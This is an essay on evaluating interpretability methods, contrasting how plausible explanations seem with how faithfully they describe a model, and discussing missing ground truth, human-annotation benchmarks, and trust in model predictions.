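# Ground truth and human plausibility in the evaluation of interpretability methods

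## What an explanation of a model claims

Interpretability is the branch of machine learning that tries to work out how a trained neural network arrives at its outputs. Its methods produce explanations, such as a photograph with some regions coloured in, a diagram of connected parts, a word attached to an internal component, or a paragraph of English. Each explanation is a claim about what a model computes or why it gave a certain output. Such a claim can be false and still seem as plausible as a true one.

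### Why a trained network needs explaining

A neural network is a long chain of simple arithmetic operations. It takes in numbers that represent the input, such as words or pixels, and a second set of numbers, called parameters or weights, determines how strongly each part of the network acts on the next. Quanta Magazine's *Why Language Models Are So Hard To Understand* (2025) describes how developers of a language model start with random weights and a simple objective, predicting the next word of a text. After each of trillions of attempts, an algorithm adjusts the weights to make the correct word slightly more likely. The developers design this procedure, but the network's strategies emerge from training. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, acknowledges in *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model* (2025) that these strategies "arrive inscrutable to us, the model's developers".

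Anyone who has the model can read every weight and record its activations, the vectors of numbers inside the network at a given layer and position while it processes an input. But a table of billions of values does not let a reader predict what the network will do with the next prompt. Studying one neuron at a time does not help much either, because single neurons tend to respond to several unrelated kinds of thing. *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Sharkey, Batson and colleagues, 2025) describes this problem in both artificial and biological networks.

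It is also unsafe to guess how a model works from how a person would do the task. Sharkey and colleagues mention image models that recognise elephants by the texture of their hide more than by their shape, and others that identify fish by the fingers of the fishermen holding them. A small network that learned modular addition (addition that wraps around, as on a clock face) used a Fourier transform, and researchers understood this only in retrospect. In each case, a person's first explanation would probably have been wrong, even though the network did its task well.

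### What goes in and what comes out

An interpretability method takes in a trained model and, usually, one or more inputs to it. Some methods only vary the input and record how the output changes. Others read the weights or the activations as well, which gives them more information but ties them to particular kinds of network, a trade-off that the book chapter *Evaluation of Interpretability Methods* discusses under the name "translucency". What comes out may concern a single output (why did this photograph get the label "wolf"?) or the role of one component across many inputs. Five forms of explanation come up again and again:

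- A feature attribution gives each part of the input a score for its importance to the output, and for images the scores usually appear as a heat map. In *Why Should I Trust You?* (2016), a classifier labelled a husky as a wolf, and the attribution picked out the snow behind the dog.
- A circuit is a subset of a network's components and connections that, according to the explanation, carries out a particular task. When Anthropic's researchers asked Claude for the capital of the state containing Dallas, they found components for "Texas" becoming active on the way to "Austin"; when they swapped in components for "California", the answer changed to "Sacramento".
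- An SAE feature label is a name for one direction in the dictionary of a sparse autoencoder (SAE), a tool that rewrites an activation as a sum of a few directions from a large learned dictionary. A person or a language model looks at the inputs on which the direction is most active and notes what they share, so a direction that peaks on passages about Houston and the Alamo might get the label "Texas".
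- NLA text is an English description of an activation, produced by a natural language autoencoder (NLA), a pair of language models of which one turns the activation into text and the other rebuilds the activation from that text. Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, applied one to a couplet whose first line ends in "grab it", and the text for the line break pointed to "rabbit" as the coming rhyme.
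- Stated reasons are the model's own account of how it reached an answer. Asked how it had added 36 and 59, Claude described carrying the 1. Anthropic's analysis of the internals found parallel paths instead, one estimating the rough size of the sum and another working out its last digit.

Some of these forms claim more than others. A heat map makes a claim only about location. *TextCAM* (2025) put two classifiers on top of the same image network, one separating cubes from balls and the other red from blue. Grad-CAM, a standard heat-map method, produced nearly identical maps for both classifiers on the same pictures, covering the object each time. Even if both maps were perfectly accurate, a reader could not tell from them which classifier depended on colour.

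A verbal label claims more, so it can be wrong in more ways. Šekrst and Geld (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining*, point out that researchers usually check a label by how well it predicts when the direction will be active. A label can pass this check even if it names something that only tends to occur alongside what the direction responds to, and it may then fail when the data change. For example, the label "Texas" might predict well on ordinary text for a direction that responds to cattle ranching.

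In a feature attribution, "important" can mean that deleting the highlighted words would lower the model's confidence in its answer, that the highlighted words alone would be enough to sustain that confidence, or that the scores predict how far the output moves when the input changes slightly. Shanklin, Němeček and Biega (2026), in *Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness*, prove that tests built on these three readings can rank the same two explanations in opposite orders. Evaluators therefore have to decide what a heat map means before they can ask whether it is true.

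### Plausibility and faithfulness

The standard terms, plausibility and faithfulness, come from work on language processing. In *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, Jacovi and Goldberg (2020) use plausibility to mean how convincing an explanation is to people, and faithfulness to mean how accurately it reflects the model's true reasoning process. They also propose treating faithfulness as a matter of degree. Explanations lose information by simplifying, so under an all-or-nothing standard a single counterexample would rule out any method.

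Shanklin and colleagues define faithfulness a little differently, as accuracy about the model's behaviour on a particular input. The two definitions usually agree, but they differ in the addition example. "It carried the 1" fits the answer 95 and every other sum the model gets right. It is wrong about the internal process, but the model's outputs would reveal the error only where carrying and the model's actual procedure lead to different mistakes. Whether the error matters depends on what the explanation is for.

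People often want an explanation as evidence of how a model reached its decision. In the United States, a lender that turns down a loan application must tell the applicant the principal reasons. Shanklin and colleagues read both the regulation and the purpose of the law behind it as requiring reasons that match the actual basis of the model's decision. A clinician who checks whether a diagnosis rests on medically relevant parts of a scan also needs an explanation that matches the actual basis. Jacovi and Goldberg consider a judge who receives a prediction that a defendant will reoffend and an explanation of that prediction. They think an explanation that convinces the judge but misdescribes the model may be the worst case. This seems right, since an obviously bad explanation would at least put the judge on guard.

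For example, suppose an image classifier for dog breeds has learned to detect a blurred background, because one breed always appeared against a blur in its training photographs. A heat map that covers the dog will be unfaithful, even though it will look right to nearly everyone. If the heat map covers the background instead, it will be faithful, but a reader who expects a dog classifier to depend on dogs may well conclude that the heat-map method is broken.

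Researchers have built models much like this one. In *Post hoc Explanations may be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation* (2022), Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues trained classifiers, including one for dog breeds, on data in which an irrelevant signal, such as a background blur, marked a single class. They confirmed that the models relied on the signal by adding it to images that a model had placed in other classes and counting how often the prediction switched to the marked class. They considered a model reliant if this happened more than 85% of the time, and normal if it happened less than 10% of the time for every signal and class. They had difficulty detecting reliance on the blur with every heat-map method they tried.

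An explanation can be both faithful and plausible. The researchers deliberately made the husky classifier bad by training it on 20 photographs chosen so that every wolf stood in snow and no husky did. Before seeing any explanations, 12 of 27 graduate students mentioned snow or the background as something the model might use; afterwards, 25 did. These students had all taken a machine learning course and would have known that classifiers pick up such shortcuts. Plausibility, unlike faithfulness, depends on the reader, so someone without that background might have found the same heat map baffling.

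Akter, Dalla Mura and colleagues (2026), in *Localization Gains from Explanation Regularization Should Not Be Interpreted as Faithfulness Gains*, used 3,064 brain scans on which radiologists had outlined the tumour. They compared an ordinary classifier with one whose training also rewarded heat maps for staying consistent when the image was flipped or cropped. With the extra objective, the hottest point of the map fell inside the tumour in 36% of cases, up from 27%, and the share of the map's total intensity inside the outline rose from 11% to 18%. A radiologist would presumably find the new maps more convincing. But on three tests of whether the highlighted regions affected the model's output, one score improved, one got worse, and one did not change.

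The experiment used a single dataset, network design and random seed, so it provides little evidence about the training method in general. It does show that the two properties can change separately. Caution is also needed with these scans because earlier work found that a model can predict the tumour type in this dataset from parts of the image outside the tumour. *A Comprehensive Study of Image Classification Model Sensitivity* (2022) reports a similar gap across a range of models. The models' heat maps overlapped the main object to about the same extent on average, but adding noise to the images revealed large differences in how much the models depended on that object.

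The terminology is unsettled. Jacovi and Goldberg note that other authors call plausibility "persuasiveness" and readability "human-interpretability", and that faithfulness is also called "fidelity", "accountability", "transparency" and "descriptive accuracy", among other names. Shanklin and colleagues add "completeness". Some of these terms also have narrower meanings. When the explanation is itself a small model, such as a decision tree, "fidelity" often means the rate at which its outputs match the original model's, even if the two compute those outputs in quite different ways. Sun (2026), in *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations*, ties plausibility to whether an explanation appears understandable, though a reader can understand a claim without believing it. Sun also distinguishes plausibility and faithfulness from utility, which is whether the explanation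 helps someone reach a goal.

From here on, plausibility means how convincing an explanation is to a human reader, or to a language model used in place of one. Faithfulness means how accurately the explanation represents what the explained model does, and it is a matter of degree.

### Labelled predictions, unlabelled explanations

Developers routinely test an image classifier by setting aside photographs that the model has not seen, comparing its answers with the correct labels, and counting the errors. This works because the labels come from a source other than the model, such as a breeder who knows the dog's breed or a biopsy that identifies the type of tumour. Correct answers that are known independently of what is being tested are called the ground truth.

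Testing an explanation in the same way would require the correct answer about the model's workings or behaviour, which ordinarily nobody has. *Evaluation of Interpretability Methods* states that real-world data contain no ground truth for explanations and that only simulated data can supply something like it. Sun says the same about the reasoning of language models. Anthropic's *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) gives this lack of ground truth as the reason its method is indirect. Because nobody knows what an activation encodes, the researchers could not check the English description directly, so they scored it by how well a second model could rebuild the activation from it.

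A person cannot determine the correct explanation of a classifier's output by studying the input alone, because the explanation also depends on what the classifier learned. *Benchmarking Attribution Methods with Relative Feature Importance* (2019) describes an experiment with two classifiers trained on the same pictures, each of which combined an object with a scene. One classifier learned to name the object and the other learned to name the scene. Removing the objects reduced the object classifier's accuracy to chance but did not reduce the scene classifier's accuracy. The correct explanation was therefore different for each classifier, even though the picture was the same.

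Researchers nonetheless use the phrase "ground truth" for human annotations. *Reliable and Responsible Foundation Models* (2026), a survey, describes HateExplain, a benchmark that uses annotators' highlights of the words that justify their decisions about a text as ground-truth explanations. The survey rightly classifies this under plausibility. The highlights are good evidence of the annotators' reasons, and a radiologist's outline is good evidence of where the tumour lies, but neither records what any model did. It helps to reserve the term "trusted ground truth" for answers that researchers have established by experiment or by building the model or its data in a known way. The background blur qualifies because Adebayo and colleagues planted it and then measured its effect.

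A few claims can be checked even in ordinary models. The NLA text for the rhyming couplet included the phrase "Wearing my white jacket" as though it came from the prompt, but reading the prompt shows that it did not. The claim that the model was planning to rhyme on "rabbit" can't be checked this way, because the plan, if there was one, is not in the text. To test it, Fraser-Taliente and colleagues changed the description to point to "mouse", converted the change back into an activation and added it to the model, which then replaced "rabbit" with the new rhyme about half the time. This is decent evidence for the planning claim, but it concerns a single line of verse and required a specially designed intervention.

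Most explanations are never examined this closely. Sharkey and colleagues complain that interpretability researchers have commonly presented hypotheses as conclusions, and the review *Unboxing the Black Box* (2025) finds no accepted measure of faithfulness for explanations of a network's internal mechanisms. In practice, a person often judges an explanation by reading it and deciding whether it makes sense. Jacovi and Goldberg object that someone who understood the model well enough to judge the explanation would not have needed it.

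## The argument that judging by plausibility is circular

Jacovi and Goldberg make this objection in one sentence, as the reason for a rule that nobody should test faithfulness by asking people to rate explanations. Spelled out, the reasoning has five steps:

1. People want an explanation of a model because they do not know how the model works.
2. To tell, by reading an explanation, whether it is true of the model, a reader would have to know how the model works.
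3. So a reader who needs the explanation cannot tell by reading it whether it is true.
4. A reader who gives a verdict anyway must be comparing the explanation with something else, usually an idea of what the model ought to do.
5. The verdict therefore measures agreement with that idea, which is plausibility.

Wang and Wang (2022), in *A Unified Study of Machine Learning Explanation Evaluation Metrics*, describe the same problem in choosing between methods. Different methods often give contradictory explanations of the same output. To know which one to trust, users would already need the knowledge of the model that they hoped to get from the explanation.

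Step 2 is the easiest to attack, because checking an answer is often much easier than finding it. *In Search of Verifiability* (2023) discusses maze solving, where a person can check a proposed route as long as they know what counts as a valid path. Perhaps a reader could also check an explanation they would never have thought of. But a person checking a route can see the maze, whereas a person reading an explanation can't see the model's workings in any form they can follow. They could run an experiment on the model, but then they would be relying on the experiment rather than on their reading of the explanation.

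The argument counts against judging explanations only by reading them, but it does not rule out using people in other ways. *A Positive Case for Faithfulness* (2026) proposes showing an observer a model's answer to a question, with or without its explanation, and asking the observer to predict the model's answer to a closely related question. A faithful explanation should make these predictions more accurate. Each prediction is checked against the model's actual answer, so the observer never has to say whether the explanation is convincing.

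Jacovi and Goldberg give evaluators five guidelines:

- Say explicitly whether an evaluation concerns plausibility or faithfulness.
- Do not use human judgements of an explanation's quality to measure faithfulness.
- Do not use human-provided "gold" labels to measure it either.
- Treat "inherently interpretable" as a claim that still needs proof, and test such models' explanations like any others.
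- Do not infer faithfulness from how well people perform a task with the explanation's help.

Many researchers, however, have judged explanations by their plausibility. *Why is plausibility surprisingly problematic as an XAI criterion?* (2023) cites a review of papers that introduced explanation methods between 2014 and 2020. Of the 181 papers with a quantitative evaluation, 68 used plausibility, the most common of twelve criteria. *Evaluating Explanation Without Ground Truth in Interpretable Machine Learning* (2019) includes plausibility in a formal evaluation framework under the name "persuasibility".

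### Human labels import the same expectation

Evaluators who want something more objective than a reader's opinion often collect human annotations once, such as boxes around objects or highlighted words, and score each explanation by its overlap with them. This scoring takes little effort and is repeatable. But the annotators marked what a person would use to do the task, usually without knowing anything about the model, so evaluators are still comparing explanations with human expectations, as in step 4.

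*Why is plausibility surprisingly problematic as an XAI criterion?* gives one reason this mistake is so easy to make. When developers test a model's predictions, human labels are often the right standard, because the model is supposed to reproduce them. An explanation method, which the paper compares to a telescope or microscope, should instead reveal whatever is in the model.

Wang and Wang argue that if a model does its task the way people expect, a faithful explanation will match the human annotations and score well. If the model does the task some other way, a faithful explanation will score badly, and an unfaithful one may score well by accident. The annotations therefore work best when the model does what people expect, which is also when people have the least to learn from an explanation.

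The worst case is a model that is right for the wrong reason, like the dog-breed classifier that relies on a blurred background. It will pass an ordinary accuracy test as long as the test photographs have the same blur. A method that highlighted the background would score worse against human annotations than one that highlighted the dog, so a developer who chose methods by these scores would tend to discard the ones that could have revealed the error.

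Wang and Wang demonstrate the effect with a simple classifier of handwritten digits. It multiplies each pixel by a weight and adds up the results, so each pixel's contribution to a score is known exactly. They evaluated this exact explanation with the Pointing Game, which tests whether the highest-scoring pixel falls inside an annotated box around the object. They then changed the weights so that the top left corner made the largest contribution. Because this added the same amount to every digit's score, accuracy stayed at 79.51%. The Pointing Game score fell from 100% to 0%, although the explanation was exact in both cases.

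A pixel that raises every digit's score equally has no influence on which digit wins, so the second map does mislead if "important" means decisive. But the Pointing Game did not detect this. The map's score fell because the corner lay outside the box, and it would have fallen just as far if the corner had decided every answer.

### A useful heat map that explains nothing

The guideline against relying on users' performance is less obvious. The reason for it is that an explanation can help people catch a model's errors without showing how the model makes its decisions. Jacovi and Goldberg illustrate this with an invented heat map that marks random content words when a text classifier is right and random punctuation when it is wrong.

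Suppose, for illustration, that the classifier sorts reviews into positive and negative and is right in 80 of 100 cases. A user who accepts its answer when the map marks content words, and reverses it when the map marks punctuation, will correct all 20 errors and score 100. The maps therefore help the user tell whether an answer is right. But the words or commas they mark were chosen at random, and the classifier may have ignored all of them, so the maps don't show how it reached its answer.

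Nobody could build this map without already knowing which answers were wrong, and Jacovi and Goldberg admit the case is extreme. But a weaker version also works. If punctuation appears in 15 of the 20 wrong cases and 5 of the 80 right ones, the same user scores 90 out of 100.

Jacovi and Goldberg also claim that any degree of correlation between plausibility and the model's performance will help users. This is too strong if the user can only keep or reverse the answer. Suppose punctuation appears in 10 of the 20 wrong cases and 20 of the 80 right ones. Punctuation is still twice as common among the errors, but a user who reverses the answer whenever it appears will fix 10 answers and spoil 20, ending up with 70 right answers instead of 80. Reversing helps only if the model is wrong more than half the time when punctuation appears. The guideline still holds, because it needs only one case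 in which performance rises and faithfulness plays no part.

*From Anecdotal Evidence to Quantitative Evaluation Methods* (2022), a review of the field, reports a related criticism that checking whether an explanation "looks reasonable" evaluates the accuracy of the model, not the faithfulness of the explanation. An accurate image classifier probably relies on the objects in the image, so its heat maps tend to look good, and evaluators credit the method that produced them.

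### Plausibility as weak evidence

The best reply to the circularity argument is that plausibility is at least weak evidence of faithfulness, even if it is not proof. Models trained on human-labelled data often learn to use the same features as people. When they do, true explanations should look sensible somewhat more often than false ones.

*Why is plausibility surprisingly problematic as an XAI criterion?* argues against this reply with a causal diagram in which plausibility and faithfulness are independent given the explanation. But this independence holds only if the model and the human standard have no common source, and training on human labels gives them one. The reply is therefore sound in principle, though we still need to ask how strong the evidence is.

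Bayes' rule gives the answer. Write F for "the explanation is faithful", U for "it is unfaithful", and L for "it looks plausible". Then

P(F | L) = P(L | F) × P(F) / [P(L | F) × P(F) + P(L | U) × P(U)]

Suppose, using numbers invented for illustration, that 30% of a method's explanations are faithful, and that 80% of the faithful ones and 70% of the unfaithful ones look plausible. Then the probability that a plausible explanation is faithful is 0.24 / (0.24 + 0.49), or about 0.33, which is only slightly higher than the 0.30 for all explanations. If only 20% of the unfaithful explanations looked plausible, the probability would be about 0.63, and plausibility would be quite useful evidence. How useful it is depends mostly on the gap between the two rates.

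An evaluator cannot learn these rates by reading more explanations, because they would learn only how many look plausible overall, which is 73% in the first example. The total would be the same if 50% of the faithful explanations and about 83% of the unfaithful ones looked plausible, but then only about 21% of plausible explanations would be faithful, compared with 30% of all explanations. To distinguish these situations, the evaluator needs cases with trusted ground truth, where explanations are already sorted into faithful and unfaithful. The starting figure of 30% has to come from such cases too. An evaluator who has them can measure a method's faithfulness directly, so plausibility adds little.

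The averages also hide differences between models. For the classifier that relies on a blurred background, perhaps only 10% of faithful explanations would look plausible, compared with 70% of unfaithful ones. With the same prior of 0.30, a plausible explanation of this model has about a 0.06 chance of being faithful. Plausibility could therefore be decent evidence across models in general but strongly misleading for the ones that most need investigation.

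Selecting for plausibility makes the problem worse. A developer who adjusts a method until its output looks right will remove unfaithful explanations that look wrong, but has no reason to remove those that look right. The rates at which faithful and unfaithful explanations look plausible both rise towards 100%, and the gap between them closes. At 98% and 97%, a plausible explanation is faithful with probability 0.30, the same as before anyone read it. This starting probability may also fall if the developer discards faithful methods because their results look odd. Herman (2017), in *The Promise and Peril of Human Evaluation for Model Interpretability*, adds that tuning explanations to human evaluations could build people's cognitive biases into them.

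Some evidence suggests a similar effect for predictions. *Why is plausibility surprisingly problematic as an XAI criterion?* compared 16 heat-map methods on classifiers that graded brain tumours, measuring plausibility by how much of each map fell inside the annotated tumour. Methods with more plausible maps on average also produced more plausible maps for wrong predictions. This is partly to be expected, since a method that highlights the tumour more often will usually do so when the classifier is wrong too. The result also concerns whether the prediction was right, not whether the map was faithful, and the methods differed in faithfulness. Still, choosing the most plausible method here would have given users more convincing support for wrong predictions.

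### Claims that a test could refute

Plausibility is easier to defend as a source of hypotheses. Leavitt and Morcos (2020), in *Towards falsifiable interpretability research*, call intuition "an indispensable first step" but complain that researchers often stop there. A vivid picture can produce a strong feeling of understanding whether or not it represents the network correctly, so they recommend being more sceptical the more intuitive a result feels. Sharkey and colleagues similarly object to presenting hypotheses as conclusions.

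They propose, as a remedy, making claims that an experiment could refute, and they show how by improving one claim in stages. The claim is about feature-selective neurons, which respond mainly to one kind of thing, such as curves. In the first version, these neurons are "the foundation" of how networks function, which is too vague to test. The next version is a prediction that researchers will find such neurons if selectivity is important. This can be tested, but finding them would prove little, since a network might contain selective neurons that it does not need. A better version is that removing them will reduce accuracy.

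The strongest version predicts that removing curve-selective neurons will reduce accuracy on images of round objects, in proportion to each neuron's selectivity. It also includes a rival hypothesis, that the network relies on patterns spread across many neurons. If so, removing such a pattern should reduce accuracy more than removing single neurons, so the researcher would learn something from either result.

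Leavitt and Morcos describe a case in which this kind of test mattered. Researchers had found a neuron in a text-prediction network whose activity tracked whether the text expressed positive or negative sentiment. "Sentiment neuron" is a natural label, and it correctly describes the neuron's activity. It also suggests that the network depends on this neuron to recognise sentiment, but when other researchers removed the neuron, the network still recognised sentiment almost as well. Removal is an imperfect test, because the network learned with the neuron in place and other neurons may duplicate its work. Still, the result is evidence against that dependence, and looking at examples could not have provided it.

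Lee, Liu and colleagues (2026) write in *Rigorous Interpretation Is a Form of Evaluation* that newer methods do better by this standard because researchers now more often intervene inside the network and state what should change. Many of the resulting claims are still hard to make precise. Changing one feature can affect several behaviours at once, or work on one input and fail on a similar one, and several different features may seem to control the same behaviour. Šekrst and Geld point out that a test is useful only if the explanation could fail it. If a researcher can blame every failure on the input, no result would count against the explanation.

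### When plausibility is a reasonable aim

Some researchers defend plausibility as a goal in its own right. *Unifying VXAI* (2025), a review of evaluation methods, includes plausibility because it helps people accept and interpret explanations. *Towards a Unified Framework for Evaluating Explanations* (2024) argues that people need plausibility to make sense of an explanation, and have to make sense of it before they can use it. It also says that useful explanations must be faithful, so it does not treat plausibility as a substitute for faithfulness.

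*Why is plausibility surprisingly problematic as an XAI criterion?* gives a good counterexample to the idea that understanding requires plausibility. Suppose a classifier that distinguishes bees from flies has learned to rely on flowers. A heat map over part of a flower may confuse people. If a caption describes the flower, anyone can understand what the classifier did, even though the explanation is still implausible as a way to recognise a bee. Clear wording can therefore do much of what plausibility is supposed to do, without requiring the model to behave as people expect.

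*Leveraging generative AI for human understanding* (2025) goes further and would allow explanations to match the model's computations less closely so that they fit the user's situation. Users in its study could not understand technically correct explanations, and some wanted explanations linked to the context of care. The paper acknowledges the risk of inaccurate explanations, and one expert interviewed for the paper warned that a false explanation in medicine might be fatal.

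The case is stronger when the goal is to decide whether a model's prediction is right. Chen, Feng and colleagues (2022), in *Machine Explanations and Human Understanding*, prove that once people have seen a prediction, an explanation derived only from the model cannot help them detect errors unless they bring some knowledge of the task. Their example is an alien who knows no human language. If a heat map highlights "basketball", the alien can learn that the model connects this string with the sports category, but has no way to tell whether it should. A human can. (The punctuation map escapes this result because it uses outside information about which answers are wrong.)

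Here the comparison with expectations in step 4 makes the explanation useful. A doctor who sees a heat map highlight the corner of a scan has a reason to doubt the diagnosis. But the doctor is judging the prediction and assuming that the map is faithful. If the map is wrong about the model, the doctor may reject a correct diagnosis.

Even for this purpose, plausibility helps only if it correlates with correct predictions. *Why is plausibility surprisingly problematic as an XAI criterion?* proves this for a simple situation in which a user either accepts the model's answer or relies on their own, and accepts more often when the explanation is plausible. If plausibility is unrelated to whether the model is right, the combined accuracy is a weighted average of the model's accuracy and the user's. For example, if a model is right 80% of the time and a doctor is right 70% of the time, together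 they will be right between 70% and 80% of the time, and the doctor would do at least as well by always accepting the model's answer.

In *From Plausible to Actionable*, Herrewijnen, Muscato and colleagues (2026) suggest treating a language model's stated reasons as arguments for people to weigh. A model could list the clinical evidence for and against several diagnoses and leave the decision to the doctor. This seems reasonable, since the doctor can check that evidence against the patient's records without knowing how the model produced it. But this approach does not help someone who wants to know why the model favoured one diagnosis, and Herrewijnen and colleagues concede that nobody can safely act on an unfaithful explanation.

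The approach also assumes that the judge can weigh arguments well. In one experiment in *A Plausible Explanation Is Enough to Mislead Multimodal Judges* (2026), AI models used as judges rejected 73.0% of wrong answers shown without explanations, but only 57.5% when the answers came with plausible explanations.

### Faithful explanations that readers misunderstand

In a later paper, *Aligning Faithful Interpretations with their Social Attribution* (2020), Jacovi and Goldberg argue that faithfulness is not enough either. They examine text classifiers in which a selector picks out some of the words and a predictor classifies the text from those words alone. Researchers had accepted the selected words as a faithful explanation because the predictor receives no other input.

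The selector could settle on an answer itself and signal it to the predictor through the positions of the words it picks, for example by choosing words near the beginning for one class and near the end for the other. Readers naturally assume instead that it chose the words for their meaning and left the decision to the predictor. To look for such signals, Jacovi and Goldberg trained another network to guess the classifier's decision from the positions alone. On one collection of film reviews, where chance was 50%, this network was right 69% of the time for one design and 54% for another, so the strength of the signal depends on the design. The positions therefore carry information about the decision, but the result does not show that the predictor uses it.

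Their other example is an invented review whose writer found a film about the history of Iran interesting but was disappointed that it was so short. Suppose the selector classifies the review as negative because "Iran" is correlated with negative reviews in its training data. It has also learned to imitate human highlights, so it passes only the word "disappointed" to the predictor, which outputs "negative". The highlight is plausible, and it is faithful in the accepted sense because the predictor received only that word, but replacing "Iran" with "Hawaii" in the review would change the output.

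Jacovi and Goldberg trace the problem to social attribution, the human habit of reading intentions into behaviour. They argue that an explanation should be accurate about the causes of a decision, and that the decision process should also match what readers will take the explanation to mean. They explicitly reject plausibility as the solution, because people who ask for an explanation want to understand the decision, not to be persuaded that it is right. They add that a persuasive explanation of a wrong answer is closer to a lie than to an honest mistake.

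Instead, they change the procedure so that the model first classifies the full text, then selects some words, and then checks that those words alone lead to the same answer. They now present the highlighted words only as evidence that supports the decision, and the check guarantees that the words do support it. On this account, readers help determine what an explanation means, but their opinion does not determine whether it is true.

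It can be unclear what would make a verbal label true. Researchers can test the claim "This network computes a Fourier transform" by comparing the network's numbers with the mathematical definition, but "This neuron represents doctors" has no such definition. Lee and colleagues imagine a model that translates English into Spanish, trained on data in which every doctor is male and every man is a doctor. One neuron makes the model choose the masculine article "el". "Doctor" and "male" describe the neuron equally well on the training data, but only "doctor" suggests that the model infers gender from profession.

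Testing the neuron on sentences about female doctors and male nurses could show which of the two labels is right. It might also show that neither is, because the network never had to distinguish the concepts and the neuron responds to the new sentences in a way no ordinary word describes. In that case, only a complete record of the neuron's responses and effects would describe it exactly, and nobody could read that record. Any readable label will be an approximation, so before scoring one, an evaluator has to decide which inputs it should cover and how many errors to allow.

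## Trust in predictions and what explanations do to it

A judge deciding whether to release a defendant receives a risk score from a model, along with the model's reasons: the defendant has missed two court dates and has been in jail before. These reasons seem sensible, so the judge gives the score some weight. The judge is assuming that missed court dates and earlier jail terms are good evidence about a defendant, and that the model based its score on them. A judge is well placed to assess the first assumption, but nobody can assess the second by reading the reasons. If the score really depended on the defendant's race, the judge's expertise would not help, because the judge applied it to reasons the model did not use.

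When trust in a prediction rests on an explanation, that trust is therefore only as good as the check someone has made of the explanation. Jacovi and Goldberg, who use this case, add that vague claims by researchers can misinform users who don't know how the technology works.

### Trust based on a record of reliability

The judge could also ignore the reasons and ask how often the score has been right. In *Grounds for trust*, Durán and Formanek (2018) defend this kind of trust for computer simulations, which go through far more steps than a person could check. They build on process reliabilism, the philosopher Alvin Goldman's theory that a belief is justified if it comes from a process that tends to produce true beliefs. Goldman's example is an espresso machine. A good cup from an unreliable machine may just be luck, but if a reliable machine makes a good cup today, the next one will probably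 be good too, and the customer can trust it without opening the machine.

Someone still has to find out which machine is reliable. Goldman's theory does not require this of the person who holds the belief, but Durán and Formanek want researchers to give reasons for relying on a procedure. They describe four sources of such reasons: tests of whether a program solves its equations correctly and matches measurements, agreement among models built in different ways, a history of successes and failures, and expert knowledge, which they consider rather weak on its own.

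In *Beyond transparency*, Durán (2025) extends the account to machine learning. A good example is AlphaFold 2, which has predicted the structures of more than 200 million proteins. Comparisons with data indicate that a high fraction of these predictions are very accurate, and Beisbart (2026), in *Epistemology of Artificial Intelligence*, thinks this record justifies believing the model's next prediction. In *Artificial Intelligence and Black-Box Medical Decisions*, London (2019) makes a similar case for medicine, where doctors often use treatments without fully understanding how they work. London argues that when causal knowledge is this incomplete, verified accuracy can matter more than an explanation.

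This reply is probably correct for many uses. A biologist who wants a protein's shape and can compare earlier predictions with measured shapes may not need an explanation. The reply is weaker in three situations.

A model's track record is evidence of how it will perform under similar conditions. *Why Should I Trust You?* describes a classifier that separated discussion-group posts about Christianity from posts about atheism. It was right on 94.0% of posts it had not seen. A second classifier, trained after researchers removed many words unlikely to be informative elsewhere, scored 88.6%. On websites about the same two subjects, the first classifier fell to 57.3% and the second to 69.0%. Someone who chose between them by their accuracy on the posts would have picked the one that did worse on the websites.

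Rare failures are also hard to rule out. If a model makes no errors in n independent test cases, the result shows with 95% confidence only that its error rate is below about 3/n. After 1,000 cases without an error, the true rate could still be 0.3%, or 3,000 errors in a million uses. Even this bound holds only if the test cases resemble later uses.

Finally, some decisions need a justification that the affected person can examine. A defendant who stays in jail can reasonably ask what in their own case led to this, and citing the model's accuracy on other defendants does not answer the question. London discusses an older idea from work on expert systems, that justifying a recommendation means showing why it is reasonable given the causal relationships and principles of the field. A record of accuracy does not show this. *Machine Learning and Knowledge* (2023) also notes that people can hold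 a human witness, but not an algorithm, accountable for a conclusion.

Durán also thinks that accuracy is not enough. He discusses a 2016 network that classified people as criminals or non-criminals from about 1,850 identity photographs, with about 95% accuracy. When its developers retrained it on randomly assigned labels, accuracy fell to 48%, which they took as evidence against overfitting. Durán argues that facial features alone cannot justify believing that a person is a criminal, however accurate the network is. On this view, reliability also depends on sound methods, relevant expertise and scrutiny by other scientists.

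That conclusion is sensible, but it makes trust in a record more dependent on explanations than it first seems. An obvious way to investigate the face classifier is to find out which parts of the photographs it used. Durán acknowledges that a defender of explanations could make this point.

Explanations help in any of these situations only if they are faithful. The standard that Durán and Formanek set for simulations can also be applied to explanation methods: someone who relies on a heat-map method should have reasons to think that it usually produces faithful heat maps. The most direct reason would be a record of how earlier maps compared with the correct answers, but those answers are usually missing.

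### From the model to the world

Scientists often want an explanation to teach them about the thing the model predicts. Oh and Jin (2026), in *Reliability, Faithfulness, and the Limits of Post-hoc Explanations of Opaque Scientific Models*, argue that an explanation showing that a model relies on a certain protein to predict a disease does not establish that the protein helps cause the disease, even if the model is perfectly reliable and the explanation perfectly faithful.

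Their argument depends on what each test compares. A test of reliability compares the model's predictions with outcomes in the world, and a test of faithfulness compares the explanation with the model. Neither compares the model with the mechanism that produced the outcomes, so even a high score on either test can't show whether the model has found that mechanism or another way to make the same predictions.

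Ptolemy's astronomy, which Durán mentions in a different context, predicted the positions of the planets well but misrepresented how they move. A faithful explanation of a Ptolemaic calculation would describe circles moving on other circles, which is how the calculation works but not how the planets move.

Oh and Jin accept that prediction alone does not require a shared mechanism, so their argument does not weaken the case for trusting AlphaFold 2's predictions. They also accept that a faithful explanation can suggest a hypothesis, if scientists then compare it with existing theory, evidence from better understood systems, or experiments on the phenomenon itself. Their argument covers circuits as well as heat maps, since the extra detail a circuit gives is about the network rather than the phenomenon.

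The same limit applies in court. Suppose the judge's explanation is faithful, so the score really does depend on missed court dates. The judge would learn something about the model, but not whether missing court dates makes people reoffend or whether reminding defendants to attend would prevent crimes.

### True explanations of bad models

*Why Should I Trust You?* tested how explanations affect trust in a classifier that labelled pictures as wolves or huskies. 27 graduate students first saw ten predictions without explanations. Eight of the predictions were right, but the classifier had labelled one husky in snow as a wolf and one wolf without snow as a husky. Ten of the students trusted it to work well in the real world. After they saw the same pictures with explanations, only three did.

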